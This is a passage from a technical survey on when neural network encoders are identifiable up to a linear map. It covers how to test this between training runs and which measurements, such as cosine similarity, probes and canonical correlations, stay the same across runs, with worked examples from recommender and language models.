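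Yet the KL divergence between the models is 0.13 for ρ = 3, 0.015 for ρ = 6 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the correct class, while the codes stay the same. The models disagree only about the wrong classes. With ρ = 12, model 1 assigns "ship" about 163,000 times the probability of "car" for a cat image, and model 2 reverses these odds. But both models give each of these classes a probability below 0.00001 on that image, so the difference adds very little to the KL divergence. The identifiability proof relies on such log-ratios of class probabilities, and it gives improbable classes the same weight as probable ones.

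Nielsen and colleagues prove the general result whenever D is at least 2 and there are at least D + 1 classes. In their simulations of such pairs of models, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as ρ rose from 3 to 18. The mean canonical correlation between the codes, which is 1 for a perfect linear relation and 0 for none, never exceeded 0.001.

As a corollary, they show that when every input has a single correct label, two models can both bring the cross-entropy loss as close to zero as we like and still have codes that no linear map relates. In the four-class example, both models give the correct class the same probability on every image, so their losses are equal for every ρ. Their codes and output vectors also have the same lengths, so adding a penalty on those lengths wouldn't separate the models either.

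### A distance that does bound the difference

To get a guarantee, Nielsen and colleagues replace the KL divergence with a distance that doesn't weight classes by their probability. For a class y, let ψ(y) be the standard deviation, over inputs, of log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x). The central part of the distance is the standard deviation over inputs of

log p(y|x)/ψ(y) − log p′(y|x)/ψ′(y)

They compute this for each class y, then repeat the calculation with y₀ in place of y in the two log-probabilities. They take the largest of all these values. An analogous term swaps the roles of inputs and classes. Two more terms, with a very small weight, compare the standard deviations themselves.

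The dissimilarity of the codes is based on a comparison of Lᵀf(x) with L′ᵀf′(x). It equals 1 minus the average singular value of the matrix of covariances between the two vectors, after each coordinate is standardised. The dissimilarity is 0 if the vectors agree up to a rotation or reflection and a rescaling of coordinates. The theorem bounds the dissimilarity by 2Dε if the distance between the predictions is at most ε and several matrices built from the codes and output vectors are invertible. A corresponding bound holds for the output vectors.

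Singular values are never negative, so the dissimilarity can't exceed 1, and the bound is informative only for ε below 1/(2D). That is 0.25 for two-dimensional codes but only 0.00065 for 768 dimensions. The theorem's conclusion is also closer to its assumption than it seems. By step 2 of the earlier proof, Lᵀf(x) is the vector of log-ratios, so the theorem uses one comparison of log-probabilities to bound another. Recovering the codes themselves requires multiplying by the inverse of Lᵀ, which can greatly magnify small differences if L is nearly singular.

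Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with D = 2 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The images of each class formed a cluster, and some clusters changed places between runs. In one run the trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships, and in another between the automobiles and the horses. These two runs had almost equal test losses, 1.19 and 1.18, but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55.

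This pair shows that equal performance doesn't imply similar codes. It is weaker evidence for the theorem about the KL divergence, because the divergence between the two runs was about 1.1, which is far from small. Fitting ten classes around the origin in two dimensions also means placing them in some order, and that order can differ between runs. Codes with more dimensions may make this kind of difference less likely.

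A second experiment used points drawn from a two-dimensional Gaussian and labelled by angle, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes. Of the 20 networks trained at each of five widths, from 16 to 256 units, only those with accuracy above 90% were kept. Wider networks had more similar codes and closer predictions under the new distance, with less variation between runs. The bound held for every pair, though it was too loose to be informative for the CIFAR-10 models. Larger networks may therefore avoid the bad solutions in practice, which fits what Roeder and colleagues found, but no theorem here guarantees this.

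### From equal predictions to true latent variables

The likelihood-ratio proof compares two learned models. If the true data-generating process also has the form of a softmax model, we can replace one of the encoders with the true latent variables and get a structural result.

Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, describe data for which this works. Each class c has a centre v_c on the unit sphere. The latent variables z of an image are a point on the sphere, drawn with density proportional to exp(κ v_c·z), so that they cluster evenly around the centre. The image is x = g*(z), where g* is injective. If the classes are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

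p(c | z) = exp(κ v_c·z) / Σ exp(κ v_c′·z)

This is a softmax with code z and output vectors κv_c. A classifier that matches these probabilities therefore has codes f(x) = A z, as long as there are enough classes and their centres are spread out.

The main theorem of Reizinger and colleagues concerns DIET, a method that treats every training image as its own class and trains the network to recognise altered versions of it. The theorem gives recovery up to a linear map, or up to a rotation or reflection and a common scale if the output vectors have length one. All images from the same true class have the same output vector. Reizinger and colleagues extend the result to ordinary classification, and report linear recovery in simulations that match the theory's assumptions and on a standard disentanglement benchmark.

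The result also depends on how the latent variables vary within each class, so cross-entropy alone is not enough. Suppose instead that they are Gaussian within each class, and that dogs vary more in colour than cats do. The log-ratio of the "dog" and "cat" probabilities then contains the square of the colour variable, and so would the codes of a perfectly trained classifier. Nielsen and colleagues add that the guarantee may not hold when training is only approximate, for the reasons above.

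Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, start from the softmax form itself. They assume that the true label probabilities are softmax(W*z) for some matrix W*, whose rank we can call r. The learned classifier applies an output matrix U to its code. If D ≥ r, every global minimiser of the cross-entropy satisfies

f(g*(z)) = A z + ν(z), with UA = W* and Uν(z) = 0

The matrix A has rank r. The term ν(z) can be any nonlinear function that the output matrix removes, like the free coordinate in the example with two candidates. So if there are ten latent variables but the labels depend on just three combinations of them, the classifier linearly determines only those three combinations. This is much weaker than recovering z up to an invertible matrix, which requires r to equal the number of latent variables. D must also equal that number to rule out the extra term ν(z).

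If D < r and the distribution of z meets some further conditions, the best encoder is generically nonlinear. Zhou and Klindt tested this threshold with r = 8 and D between 2 and 10, for three latent distributions. A nonlinear encoder matched the true probabilities better than a linear one in every test with D < 8, and both matched them almost perfectly when D was 8 or more.

In this theorem, the assumption about the labels determines which latent variables count as the true ones. Suppose people label objects "large" or "small" with log-odds that are linear in the logarithm of size. The classifier then recovers log size, so its codes are a nonlinear function of size. Someone who regards size as the true latent variable would conclude that linear recovery had failed, even though the classifier was perfect.

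### Encoders trained without a decoder

Joint-embedding methods use neither reconstruction nor labels. They train an encoder to give similar codes to pairs of related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames. The encoder could do this by giving every input the same code, so these methods need a way to prevent that. LeJEPA does so by pushing the distribution of the codes towards a standard Gaussian.

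*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* proves a structural result for this method. The latent variables z must be independent standard Gaussians, as many as there are code dimensions, and the second view's latent variables must be

z′ = ρ z + √(1 − ρ²) η

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Let h(z) = f(g*(z)) be the code. If the codes are exactly standard Gaussian, the average of ‖h(z′) − h(z)‖² is at least 2(1 − ρ)D, and it reaches this minimum only if h(z) = Qz for a rotation or reflection Q.

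The proof splits each coordinate of h into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, using polynomials that are uncorrelated under the Gaussian distribution. The part of degree d has correlation ρᵈ between the two views, so any variance in the nonlinear parts makes the two codes less alike.

This excludes the swirl, which a test on the distribution of the codes can't detect. The swirl sends opposite points to opposite points, so it has no even-degree terms. Only about 32% of its variance is linear, and the rest has degree 3 or higher. For ρ = 0.9 and D = 2, the correlation is therefore at most 0.32 × 0.9 + 0.68 × 0.729 = 0.78, and the average squared distance is at least 0.86, compared with 0.4 for a rotation.

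Near-optimal training also gives a guarantee here, which the KL divergence couldn't provide for softmax models. If the codes have zero mean and identity covariance, and the average squared distance is within δ of its minimum, then the mean squared difference between h(z) and Qz is at most

r + r², with r = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

For ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.018, r is 0.1 and the bound is 0.11. In simulations with Gaussian latent variables with up to 1,024 dimensions, linear recovery had an R² above 0.999. The encoder's architecture matched the map that generated the data, so these simulations test the objective under favourable conditions.

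The paper also proves a converse showing that the Gaussian assumption is necessary. If the latent variables are independent, keep the same distribution in both views and change by additive noise, then every optimal whitened code is guaranteed to be linear only when the latent variables are Gaussian.

The assumption that all latent variables share one value of ρ also matters. Suppose z₁ changes slowly between frames, with a correlation of 0.95, while z₂ has a correlation of 0.6. Then (z₁² − 1)/√2 has variance 1, is uncorrelated with z₁, and has a correlation of 0.95² ≈ 0.90 between frames. An objective that requires only whitened codes would therefore encode z₁ twice, once directly and once through its square, and drop z₂. Requiring fully Gaussian codes rules out this particular solution, but the theorem doesn't cover latent variables that change at different speeds, as they do in most videos.

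## Testing whether two encoders differ only by a linear map

The theorems describe perfectly trained models, so for two actual encoders we have to fit a linear map between their codes and measure the remaining error. This error is hard to interpret by itself, so it helps to fit several kinds of map to the same codes and compare their errors.

### The procedure

1. Train several models that differ only in their random seed. Five models give ten pairs, though not ten independent results, since each model appears in four of the pairs. Check that the models reach similar losses and produce similar outputs.
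2. Encode the same data with every model, using data that none of them saw in training. Split the codes into a fitting part and a scoring part.
3. Centre the codes by subtracting each encoder's mean code on the fitting part.
4. On the fitting part, find the best signed permutation, the best rigid map, the best linear map and a flexible nonlinear map from f(x) to f′(x).
5. On the scoring part, compute R² for each map, the share of the variance of f′ that it explains.
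6. Swap f and f′ and repeat.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one-to-one matching of coordinates. The Procrustes method computes the singular value decomposition USVᵀ of the cross-covariance matrix between f′ and f, then takes Q = UVᵀ as the best rotation or reflection. Least squares gives the linear map. For the flexible map, we can train a small network to predict the linear map's residuals, which makes a poor fit easy to spot.

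Suppose the two coordinates of f are independent standard normal variables. With plenty of data, the maps explain these percentages of the variance of f′:

| How f′ relates to f | Signed permutation | Rigid | Linear | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 41 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplied by the example matrix A | 67 | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Passed through the swirl | 9 | 13 | 32 | 100 |
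| One coordinate shared, the other unrelated | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

(The zeros in the last row arise because a rigid map can't shrink the unrelated coordinate, which adds as much error as the shared one removes.)

If the rigid map does much better than the permutation, distances are preserved between runs but individual coordinates aren't. If the linear map does much better than the rigid one, the encoders stretch or shear the codes differently, so distances aren't preserved either. Linear identifiability allows both differences. A flexible map that does clearly better than the linear one, as with the swirl, is evidence against linear identifiability, because the relation between the codes is then curved.

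A high flexible score is not evidence of linear identifiability, because any two encoders that give different codes to different images are related by some bijection, which a flexible enough map can learn. When the flexible score is low, f may lack information that f′ contains, or the fit may have failed. To check the fit, we can warp one encoder's codes with a known map, such as the swirl, and see whether the flexible map recovers it.

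Skipping the alignment can make a reproducible representation look unstable. *Features of SAEs are universal*, a LessWrong post, gives an example with sparse autoencoders, which have many code coordinates but activate only a few at a time. The post applies autoencoders trained on the activations of one Pythia language model to those of the same model trained from another seed. At every layer from the second block onward, the autoencoders did worse than guessing the mean, but applying the best rotation first fixed the problem.

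### Both directions and the condition number

A good score in one direction doesn't imply a good score in the other. Let f again have two independent standard normal coordinates, and let

f′(x) = (c₁ + e₁, 0.01c₂ + e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are small training errors with standard deviation 0.01. A linear map from f to f′ explains 99.98% of the variance, because nearly all the variance of f′ lies in its first coordinate. In the other direction, the best linear map explains only 75%, since half the variance in the second coordinate of f′ is error.

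We can detect this problem from the condition number of the fitted matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, divided by the smallest. Here it is 100, compared with 2.6 for the example matrix A and infinity for a singular matrix. When the condition number is large, small errors in one encoder's codes can become large errors when we translate them into the other's. A large condition number is still consistent with linear identifiability, which requires only that the matrix be invertible.

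### Why the scores need separate data

Suppose we try to predict a variable from 512 random features that have nothing to do with it, using 1,000 data points. Least squares will still find a combination of the features that happens to fit those points. The expected R² on them is

512/999 ≈ 0.51

where the denominator is 999 because centring uses up one degree of freedom. On new points the same fit has an R² of about −1, meaning that its squared error is twice that of guessing the mean. With 10,000 points, the two figures are about 0.05 and −0.05.

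The problem is the same when we predict all 512 coordinates of a second encoder, because least squares fits each coordinate separately. Someone who scored the map on the points used to fit it could therefore report that it explains half the variance in the second encoder's outputs, even if the two encoders are unrelated. If the data are scarce, a penalty on the size of the matrix reduces the overfitting, but we still have to score the map on points that weren't used to fit it.

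An affine map can score well on held-out images even when the two encoders don't differ by an affine map. If a classifier gives all images of a class almost the same code, an affine map can usually match the class codes of any two runs, as with the collapsed iVAE. With ten classes and 512 coordinates, it will score close to 1 on new images of the same classes. We can guard against this by fitting the map on some classes and scoring it on others, or by subtracting each class's mean code before fitting.

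### Four common measures of similarity

R² adds up variance across directions, so directions with a large variance dominate it. If two encoders share a coordinate with variance 99 but have unrelated second coordinates with variance 1, R² is 0.99. That value may be appropriate if the second coordinate is noise, but it is misleading if that coordinate distinguishes healthy cells from diseased ones.

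Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives every direction the same weight. It finds the pair of directions, one in each set of codes, whose projections correlate most strongly, then repeats this among directions whose projections are uncorrelated with those already found. Equivalently, we can whiten both sets of codes and take the singular values of their cross-covariance matrix. All the correlations are 1 exactly when an invertible linear map relates the centred codes. In the example with variances 99 and 1, the correlations are 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5.

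CCA overfits badly when there are few points. For two unrelated encoders with 512 coordinates each and 1,000 points, at least 25 canonical correlations are exactly 1, because two 512-dimensional subspaces of a 999-dimensional space must share at least 25 dimensions. The mean correlation is about 0.65. Roeder and colleagues also point out that most of the variance in a deep network's codes tends to lie in relatively few dimensions, and that the many noisy dimensions that remain can produce spurious correlations.

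They therefore also used SVCCA, which applies PCA to each set of codes and keeps only the top few components before running CCA. This removes low-variance noise but makes the result depend on the scale of each coordinate. Suppose f(x) = (c₁, c₂), with independent coordinates of variances 9 and 4, and f′(x) = (c₁, 10c₂). If we keep one component, PCA selects c₁ from the first encoder and c₂ from the second, so SVCCA returns 0 even though the codes are exactly linearly related. SVCCA can also overstate similarity by discarding the directions in which two encoders disagree.

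The Procrustes error is the distance that remains between two sets of codes after the best rigid map aligns them. It suits claims about distances, but it stays above zero when the encoders differ by a stretch or shear. For the example matrix A, the best rigid map leaves 18% of the variance unexplained, although the relation is perfectly linear. The error also grows with the size of the codes, so it must be normalized to compare different models, and the choice of normalization can change their ranking.

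### The experiments of Roeder and colleagues

In 2020, Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem using the mean canonical correlation, computed on a subset of the training data. They started with a simulation that met all the theorem's conditions. They drew points from a two-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 3 and divided them into 18 classes by angle. The diversity condition requires only three classes when the codes are two-dimensional.

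To make sure the models could represent the true probabilities, they first fitted a network to these labels and then used its predictions as the new ground truth. They then trained two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights to predict the new labels. The mean correlation between their codes reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps. After the linear alignment, a plot of one network's first coordinate against the other's was close to a straight line. This is good evidence that ordinary training can find the solution the theorem describes, at least under favorable conditions.

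The second experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs and a contrastive method. Given a patch from the top half of an image, the model had to identify the patch from the bottom half of the same image among patches from other images. The codes had 64 dimensions. The mean correlation increased during training and was higher after training on more data. With the amount of data fixed, it also increased as the researchers widened the hidden layers from 64 to 8,192 units. They used five pairs of models to estimate the uncertainty in the comparisons of data amount and layer width.

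These trends fit the theorem, which describes the limit of unlimited data and perfect training. They also suggest that a low correlation in a small model may be weak evidence about identifiability. But they don't rule out a nonlinear difference that shrinks for some other reason, because the researchers didn't compare the linear map with a flexible one.

The last experiment compared every pair of models among four published sizes of GPT-2, each fed about 2,000 sentences. It used SVCCA, keeping 16, 64, 256 or 768 components, at the last hidden layer and at three earlier layers. The codes in the last layer, the only one the theorem covers, were much more strongly correlated between models than those in the earlier layers.

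This supports the theorem less directly than the simulation does. The four models have different numbers of layers, so their earlier layers may not correspond to the same stages of processing. But the last layer serves the same function in all four, which could make its codes more similar even if they weren't close to a linear match.

### Pairs of pretrained models

Nelson and colleagues compared pairs of larger models, including two pairs of masked autoencoders. They measured the average distance between matching codes after applying the best map of each kind, then divided it by the latent diameter. Their rigid maps also include a common scale factor. The table uses their names for the models. Lower numbers mean better agreement.

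| Pair | Type of model | Permutation | Rigid | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M-0 and Pythia-160M-1 | Language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 |
| MAE-timm and MAE-original | Masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 |
| CheXpert-small and CheXpert-base | Masked autoencoder | 0.218 | 0.104 | 0.048 |
| ResNet-18-fc-1 and ResNet-18-fc-2 | Image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 |

(They also aligned the codes with ICA, which belongs to the problem of removing the remaining linear map.)

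For Pythia and ResNet-18, the codes come from the layer just before the softmax, where the theorem of Roeder and colleagues predicts an exact linear relation if the models make identical predictions. Yet these two pairs have the largest linear errors, and a linear map improves on a rigid one by only 13% for Pythia and 15% for ResNet-18. Nelson and colleagues describe the linear alignment of the language models as excellent, which seems too generous given that the masked autoencoders' linear errors are about a third as large. The Pythia result doesn't contradict the theorem, because the two models presumably don't make identical predictions, but it shows that the relation between two real models' codes can differ noticeably from an exact linear one.

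The masked autoencoders have a nonlinear decoder, so the near-isometry theorem applies and bounds their rigid error. Their rigid errors of 0.109 and 0.104 are well below one latent diameter, though the theorem's bound is too loose for realistic decoders to predict this. Allowing a linear map reduces the error by 67% for the first pair and 54% for the second. If both decoders in a pair preserved distances, a linear map would improve little on a rigid one. The results therefore support linear agreement between masked autoencoders better than the rigid agreement the theorem predicts. The MNIST slope experiment tests the theorem more closely because it varied the distortion directly.

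Some of the difference between the rigid and linear errors may come from overfitting. The codes come from the models' own training data, and Nelson and colleagues describe all the errors as in-sample. Since every centred rigid map is also linear, the linear map must fit at least as well on the points used for fitting, even if the true relation is rigid plus noise. For Pythia's 768-dimensional codes, a rough calculation suggests that overfitting could explain the whole difference if there were about 2,000 points. For MAE-timm and MAE-original, overfitting could explain the whole difference only if there were barely more images than code coordinates, so most of the difference there is probably real.

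Dividing by the latent diameter also makes the errors hard to interpret. The diameter depends only on the two most distant codes, so one outlier can make every error look small. If a single code lies ten times as far from the mean as the others, a map that always predicts the mean has an error of about 0.1. If the codes instead form a high-dimensional Gaussian cloud, the same map has an error of about 0.6. Pythia's linear error of 0.131 would mean that the linear map explains about 95% of the variance if predicting the mean gave an error of 0.6, but only about 24% if it gave 0.15. Predicting the mean can't give an error much below 0.15, because the rigid fit could have used its scale factor to shrink all its predictions to the mean. Reporting the error of predicting the mean would have shown how much of the variance the linear map explains.

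The masked-autoencoder comparison uses CheXpert-small and CheXpert-base, which differ in size, so they aren't retrainings of one model. It also compares codes averaged over image patches. Patch-level differences can cancel in the average, so good agreement between the averages doesn't guarantee that the codes of individual patches agree.

### Testing against known latent variables

We need data for which we know z to test a structural claim. We can draw z from a chosen distribution, generate data from it with a chosen g*, train the autoencoder on the data alone, and then run the same test with z in place of f′. Breaking the theorem's assumptions one at a time is also useful. If the encoder recovers z just as well without an assumption, the theorem may not explain why it succeeds.

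Testing the linear fit in both directions matters here too. In the two-ball experiment described earlier, predicting the 25-dimensional codes linearly from the four positions would have shown whether the codes contained nonlinear functions of the positions.

R² has to come from a linear regression, because a flexible regression can reach an R² of 1 for any encoder that loses no information. Many papers also report MCC, the mean correlation coefficient, which matches each true variable with one code coordinate and averages the correlations. A third common measure, DCI-D, is computed by training a predictor of the true variables from the code and checking whether each coordinate matters for only one variable.

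Joshi and colleagues tested these measures on constructed codes instead of trained encoders, so that they knew the correct answer and could rule out training problems. By default, they used 1,000 points, five true variables and five random seeds. They classified the test cases by the relationship between the true variables and by the type of code. The true variables can be independent or correlated, or one can be an exact function of one or more others. The codes can keep the variables separate, transform each one nonlinearly, mix them linearly, omit some, spread them over extra coordinates, or contain only noise.

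They then asked for four properties. A score should not change merely because the true variables are correlated. It should not penalise an encoder for omitting a variable that the others determine, but it should penalise any real loss. Extra coordinates should not change it, and random codes should score about zero. No measure had all four properties:

| Test case | MCC | DCI-D | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
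| Linear mixture of strongly correlated variables | Up to 0.97 | Near 0 | Not affected |
| One of ten independent variables kept | 1.0 | Low | About 0.1 |
| Linear mixture spread over ever more coordinates | Too high | Rises from 0.42 to 0.80 | Stable |
| Random codes, few points | Up to 0.83 or more | Somewhat too high | About 0 |

(The caption of the paper's opening figure says that DCI-D gives a perfect score when nine of ten variables are lost, but the detailed results show MCC doing this.)

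The running example shows that MCC depends on the correlation between the latent variables, even when the mixing stays the same. The matrix A turns (z₁, z₂) into (z₁ + z₂, z₂). If the variables are independent with equal variance, MCC is 0.85. If their correlation is 0.9, MCC rises to 0.99. For the codes z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂, the same change lowers MCC from 0.71 to 0.60. In both cases, MCC does not test whether two encoders differ only by a linear map, because it penalises mixing that linear identifiability allows.

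MCC can also be low when the codes fully contain the variables. When Joshi and colleagues spread each variable over several coordinates, for instance as sin z and cos z, no single coordinate correlated perfectly with it. MCC fell from about 0.85 with two coordinates per variable to about 0.65 with ten.

Of the measures in the table, R² is the best suited to linear identifiability because linear mixing doesn't affect it. Joshi and colleagues computed it on a held-out fifth of the data, which explains its good result on random codes. But R² can be too high when variables are correlated. If two variables have a correlation of 0.9 and the code contains only the first, R² is 1 for the first and 0.81 for the second. The average of 0.905 suggests near-complete recovery, even though the code has lost everything that distinguishes the second variable from the first. R² can also be too low when the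 encoder omits a variable that two others determine, because the regression may fail to reconstruct it.

For random codes, Joshi and colleagues recommend distrusting MCC once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of points. Their own formula suggests a different rule. Up to a constant, it puts the score of random codes at

√(2 log D / N)

for D coordinates and N points. With D = 512 and N = 1,000, the ratio is 0.51 but the formula gives only 0.11. The 0.83 that they measured at a ratio of 0.5 therefore probably comes from a very small sample. The number of points matters much more than the ratio, and their other suggestion, to report the score of random codes alongside the real one, is safer than any fixed threshold.

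Their tests don't cover discrete variables or encoders that return a distribution. They also leave open how often these errors occur with trained encoders.

### What agreement and disagreement between seeds can mean

Codes from different runs can be linear maps of each other without being linear maps of z, for instance if every run learns z³. If z is standard normal, a linear map between two such codes has an R² of 1, but one between either code and z has an R² of only 0.6. More seeds wouldn't expose the difference, because they leave the data, architecture, loss and optimiser unchanged. Varying the architecture as well would make agreement between runs more convincing, but all the architectures might still learn z³.

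Disagreement between two encoders is more informative about structural claims than agreement. Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability, so a clearly curved relation between the codes of two fully trained encoders would refute a claim of linear recovery.

It is hard to know whether both encoders are fully trained. Lowering the learning rate and continuing both runs is a check that takes little compute. If the losses fall and a linear map between the encoders fits better, the disagreement came at least partly from incomplete optimisation. If the losses stay level, we can repeat the comparison with more data and wider networks, as Roeder and colleagues did, and see whether the nonlinear difference persists.

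Equal losses don't prove that training has succeeded, because two runs can get stuck at the same loss above the minimum. With simulated data, we can check this by starting another run at the known correct solution. If its loss is clearly lower than the others', they were stuck. If it is the same, the loss doesn't distinguish the correct codes from those the other runs found.

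## What can and cannot be read from a latent space fixed up to a linear map

Suppose two trained encoders pass the tests in the previous section and their codes are centred to leave out shifts, so that f′(x) = A f(x) for some invertible matrix A. A finding about the first encoder also holds for the second if it is still true after we replace every code c with Ac.

### What every invertible matrix preserves

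These findings survive, each for a reason that takes one line of algebra:

- Linear separability. If w·c + b is positive for one class and negative for another, then w′ = A⁻ᵀw separates the new codes with the same b, because w′·(Ac) = wᵀA⁻¹Ac = w·c. (A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse.)
- The predictions of the best unregularised linear probe. Since w′·(Ac) = (Aᵀw′)·c, the probes on the new codes produce exactly the same set of predictions as the probes on the old ones, so the best prediction is the same.
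- The dimension of a subspace. If a₁Av₁ + … + aₖAvₖ = A(a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ) is zero, so is a₁v₁ + … + aₖvₖ, so independent directions stay independent.
- Parallel differences. If c₂ − c₁ = t(c₄ − c₃), then Ac₂ − Ac₁ = t(Ac₄ − Ac₃).
- Position along a line. Since A((1 − t)a + tb) = (1 − t)Aa + tAb, a code a third of the way from a to b stays a third of the way along.
- Mahalanobis distance, which measures the difference d between two codes relative to the covariance Σ of all the codes, as √(dᵀΣ⁻¹d). The new covariance is AΣAᵀ, and (Ad)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ad) = dᵀΣ⁻¹d.

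The result about probes assumes a single best prediction. With fewer labelled examples than code coordinates, many probes usually fit the examples perfectly but disagree on new data. Training then picks one, usually by a rule that depends on lengths, so the choice can differ between encoders.

Mahalanobis distance is the same as Euclidean distance after whitening. It gives every direction equal weight, including directions that are mostly noise, and it changes if we compute Σ from a different dataset.

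### What it can change

The running matrix A, with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), leaves the code (1, 0) unchanged and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1). The two codes are at a right angle before the map, with a cosine similarity of 0, and 45 degrees apart after it, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. A researcher would call the two images with these codes unrelated after one training run and fairly similar after the other, even though both autoencoders reconstruct them identically.

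Because A changes distances, it can also change the nearest neighbour. For example, if an image has the code (0, 0) and two others have the codes (0, 1) and (1.2, 0), the nearest is the one at (0, 1), at distance 1. After multiplication by A, that image is 1.41 away and the other is still 1.2 away, so the other is now the nearest.

A linear map can change the principal directions. If c₁ and c₂ are uncorrelated with variances 9 and 4, the first principal component of the old codes is c₁ alone. For the new codes it is 0.93c₁ + 1.29c₂, and c₂ accounts for 46% of its variance. Single coordinates also lose their meaning. If c₁ was slant and c₂ was stroke thickness, the first new coordinate is slant plus thickness.

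Ridge regression adds α‖w‖² to a probe's squared error to reduce overfitting. Let c₁ and c₂ be uncorrelated with variance 1, let the target be c₂, and let α = 1. The best ridge probe on the old codes predicts 0.5c₂. On the new codes it predicts 0.2c₁ + 0.6c₂, so it depends on c₁, which is uncorrelated with the target. Without the penalty, both probes would predict c₂ exactly. Penalising the variance of the predictions, wᵀΣw, instead of the squared length of w would make the two probes' predictions match.

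*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts many common measures by the largest class of maps that leaves them unchanged. The table below sorts the properties in this section the same way.

| Property | Any invertible matrix | Rotation or reflection with a common scale | Rotation or reflection only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear separability | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
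| Predictions of the best unregularised probe | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Dimension of a subspace | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Parallel differences | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Position along a line | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Mahalanobis distance | Preserved | Preserved | Preserved |
| Cosine similarity | Can change | Preserved | Preserved |
| Nearest neighbours | Can change | Preserved | Preserved |
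| Principal directions | Can change | Preserved | Preserved |
| Euclidean distance | Can change | Can change | Preserved |
| Predictions of a ridge probe | Can change | Can change | Preserved |
| Best features of a sparse autoencoder | Can change | Can change | Preserved |
| Meaning of a single coordinate | Can change | Can change | Can change |

("Preserved" for principal directions means that they rotate along with the codes.)

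Yao and colleagues apply this to the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions. The hypothesis doesn't depend on lengths or angles, but researchers often support it with cosines and variance spectra, which do. A claim that is independent of the training run can therefore be supported by measurements that vary between runs.

### Cosine similarity in recommender models

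The best-known published case concerns recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear autoencoders that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Engineers often reuse the item vectors to find similar items by cosine similarity.

Kunin and colleagues' analysis implies that an L2 penalty on the product of the encoder and decoder matrices still allows the latent space to be transformed by any invertible matrix. For example, we can rescale the coordinates of the item vectors without changing the model's recommendations if we apply the inverse scaling to the user vectors. This rescaling can change the cosine between items. Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0, but dividing the second coordinate by 10 raises it to 0.98, and dividing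 the first by 10 instead lowers it to −0.98.

Steck and colleagues found that when a model has as many latent dimensions as items, one rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items exactly zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five clusters, and trained models with 50 latent dimensions. Three reasonable rescalings of the same trained solution gave very different patterns of item similarity.

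Penalising the user and item vectors separately determines them up to a rotation or reflection, so their cosines are unique and reproducible. Steck and colleagues leave open whether these cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning. They also suggest comparing users by their predicted scores instead of their latent vectors, which avoids the problem because every solution predicts the same scores. Their proofs cover only linear models, though they expect deep networks to have similar or worse problems.

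Yao and colleagues found the same freedom inside transformers. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector through their dot product. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose therefore leaves the output unchanged but changes the cosines between keys. Rotary position encodings reduce this freedom without removing it. The KeyDiff method saves memory by discarding stored keys according to these cosines, so two sets of weights that compute the same function could discard different tokens. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they object to using key cosines to explain what the model computes unless someone shows that the cosines are stable across training runs.

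### Choosing an inner product

Cosines and lengths depend on the choice of inner product, usually a·b. With the inner product aᵀMb, they are the same in every run if M becomes A⁻ᵀMA⁻¹ whenever the codes z become Az. For example, Mahalanobis distance meets this condition because it uses M = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the codes.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that also reflects meaning. They started from the ambiguity of softmax models described earlier, and proposed that concepts which can vary freely of each other, such as the language of a word and its gender, should be perpendicular. They further assumed that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two such concepts are uncorrelated. One inner product that meets these requirements is

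⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ v

where u and v are differences between output vectors and Cov(g) is the covariance of the output vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted equally. By the same algebra as for Mahalanobis distance, no invertible matrix changes its value. The requirements still leave one free number per dimension, however, and Park and colleagues set all of these to 1 because they had no principle for choosing them.

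They tested it on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter language model LLaMA-2. For 26 of them, the differences between matching words, such as "king" and "queen", lined up with the concept's average direction much better than differences between random words did. Most pairs of concept directions were nearly perpendicular, except those for related concepts, such as different verb forms.

The perpendicular pairs are weak evidence because two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.016. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) makes this objection to similar results about categories and hierarchies of concepts, arguing that they are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. tested those results on more than 900 concepts.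 The same caution applies to *When Language Representations Interact*, which reports that language concepts in three multilingual models are largely separable under this inner product.

Park and colleagues' steering experiments are better evidence, because a random direction should not produce the same results. They used the inner product to convert the male-to-female direction for words into a vector, which they added to the codes. For the prompt "Long live the", this made "queen" the most likely next word. Across their test prompts, it raised the odds of "queen" against "king" but left the odds of "King" against "king" almost unchanged.

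### Probes and steering vectors

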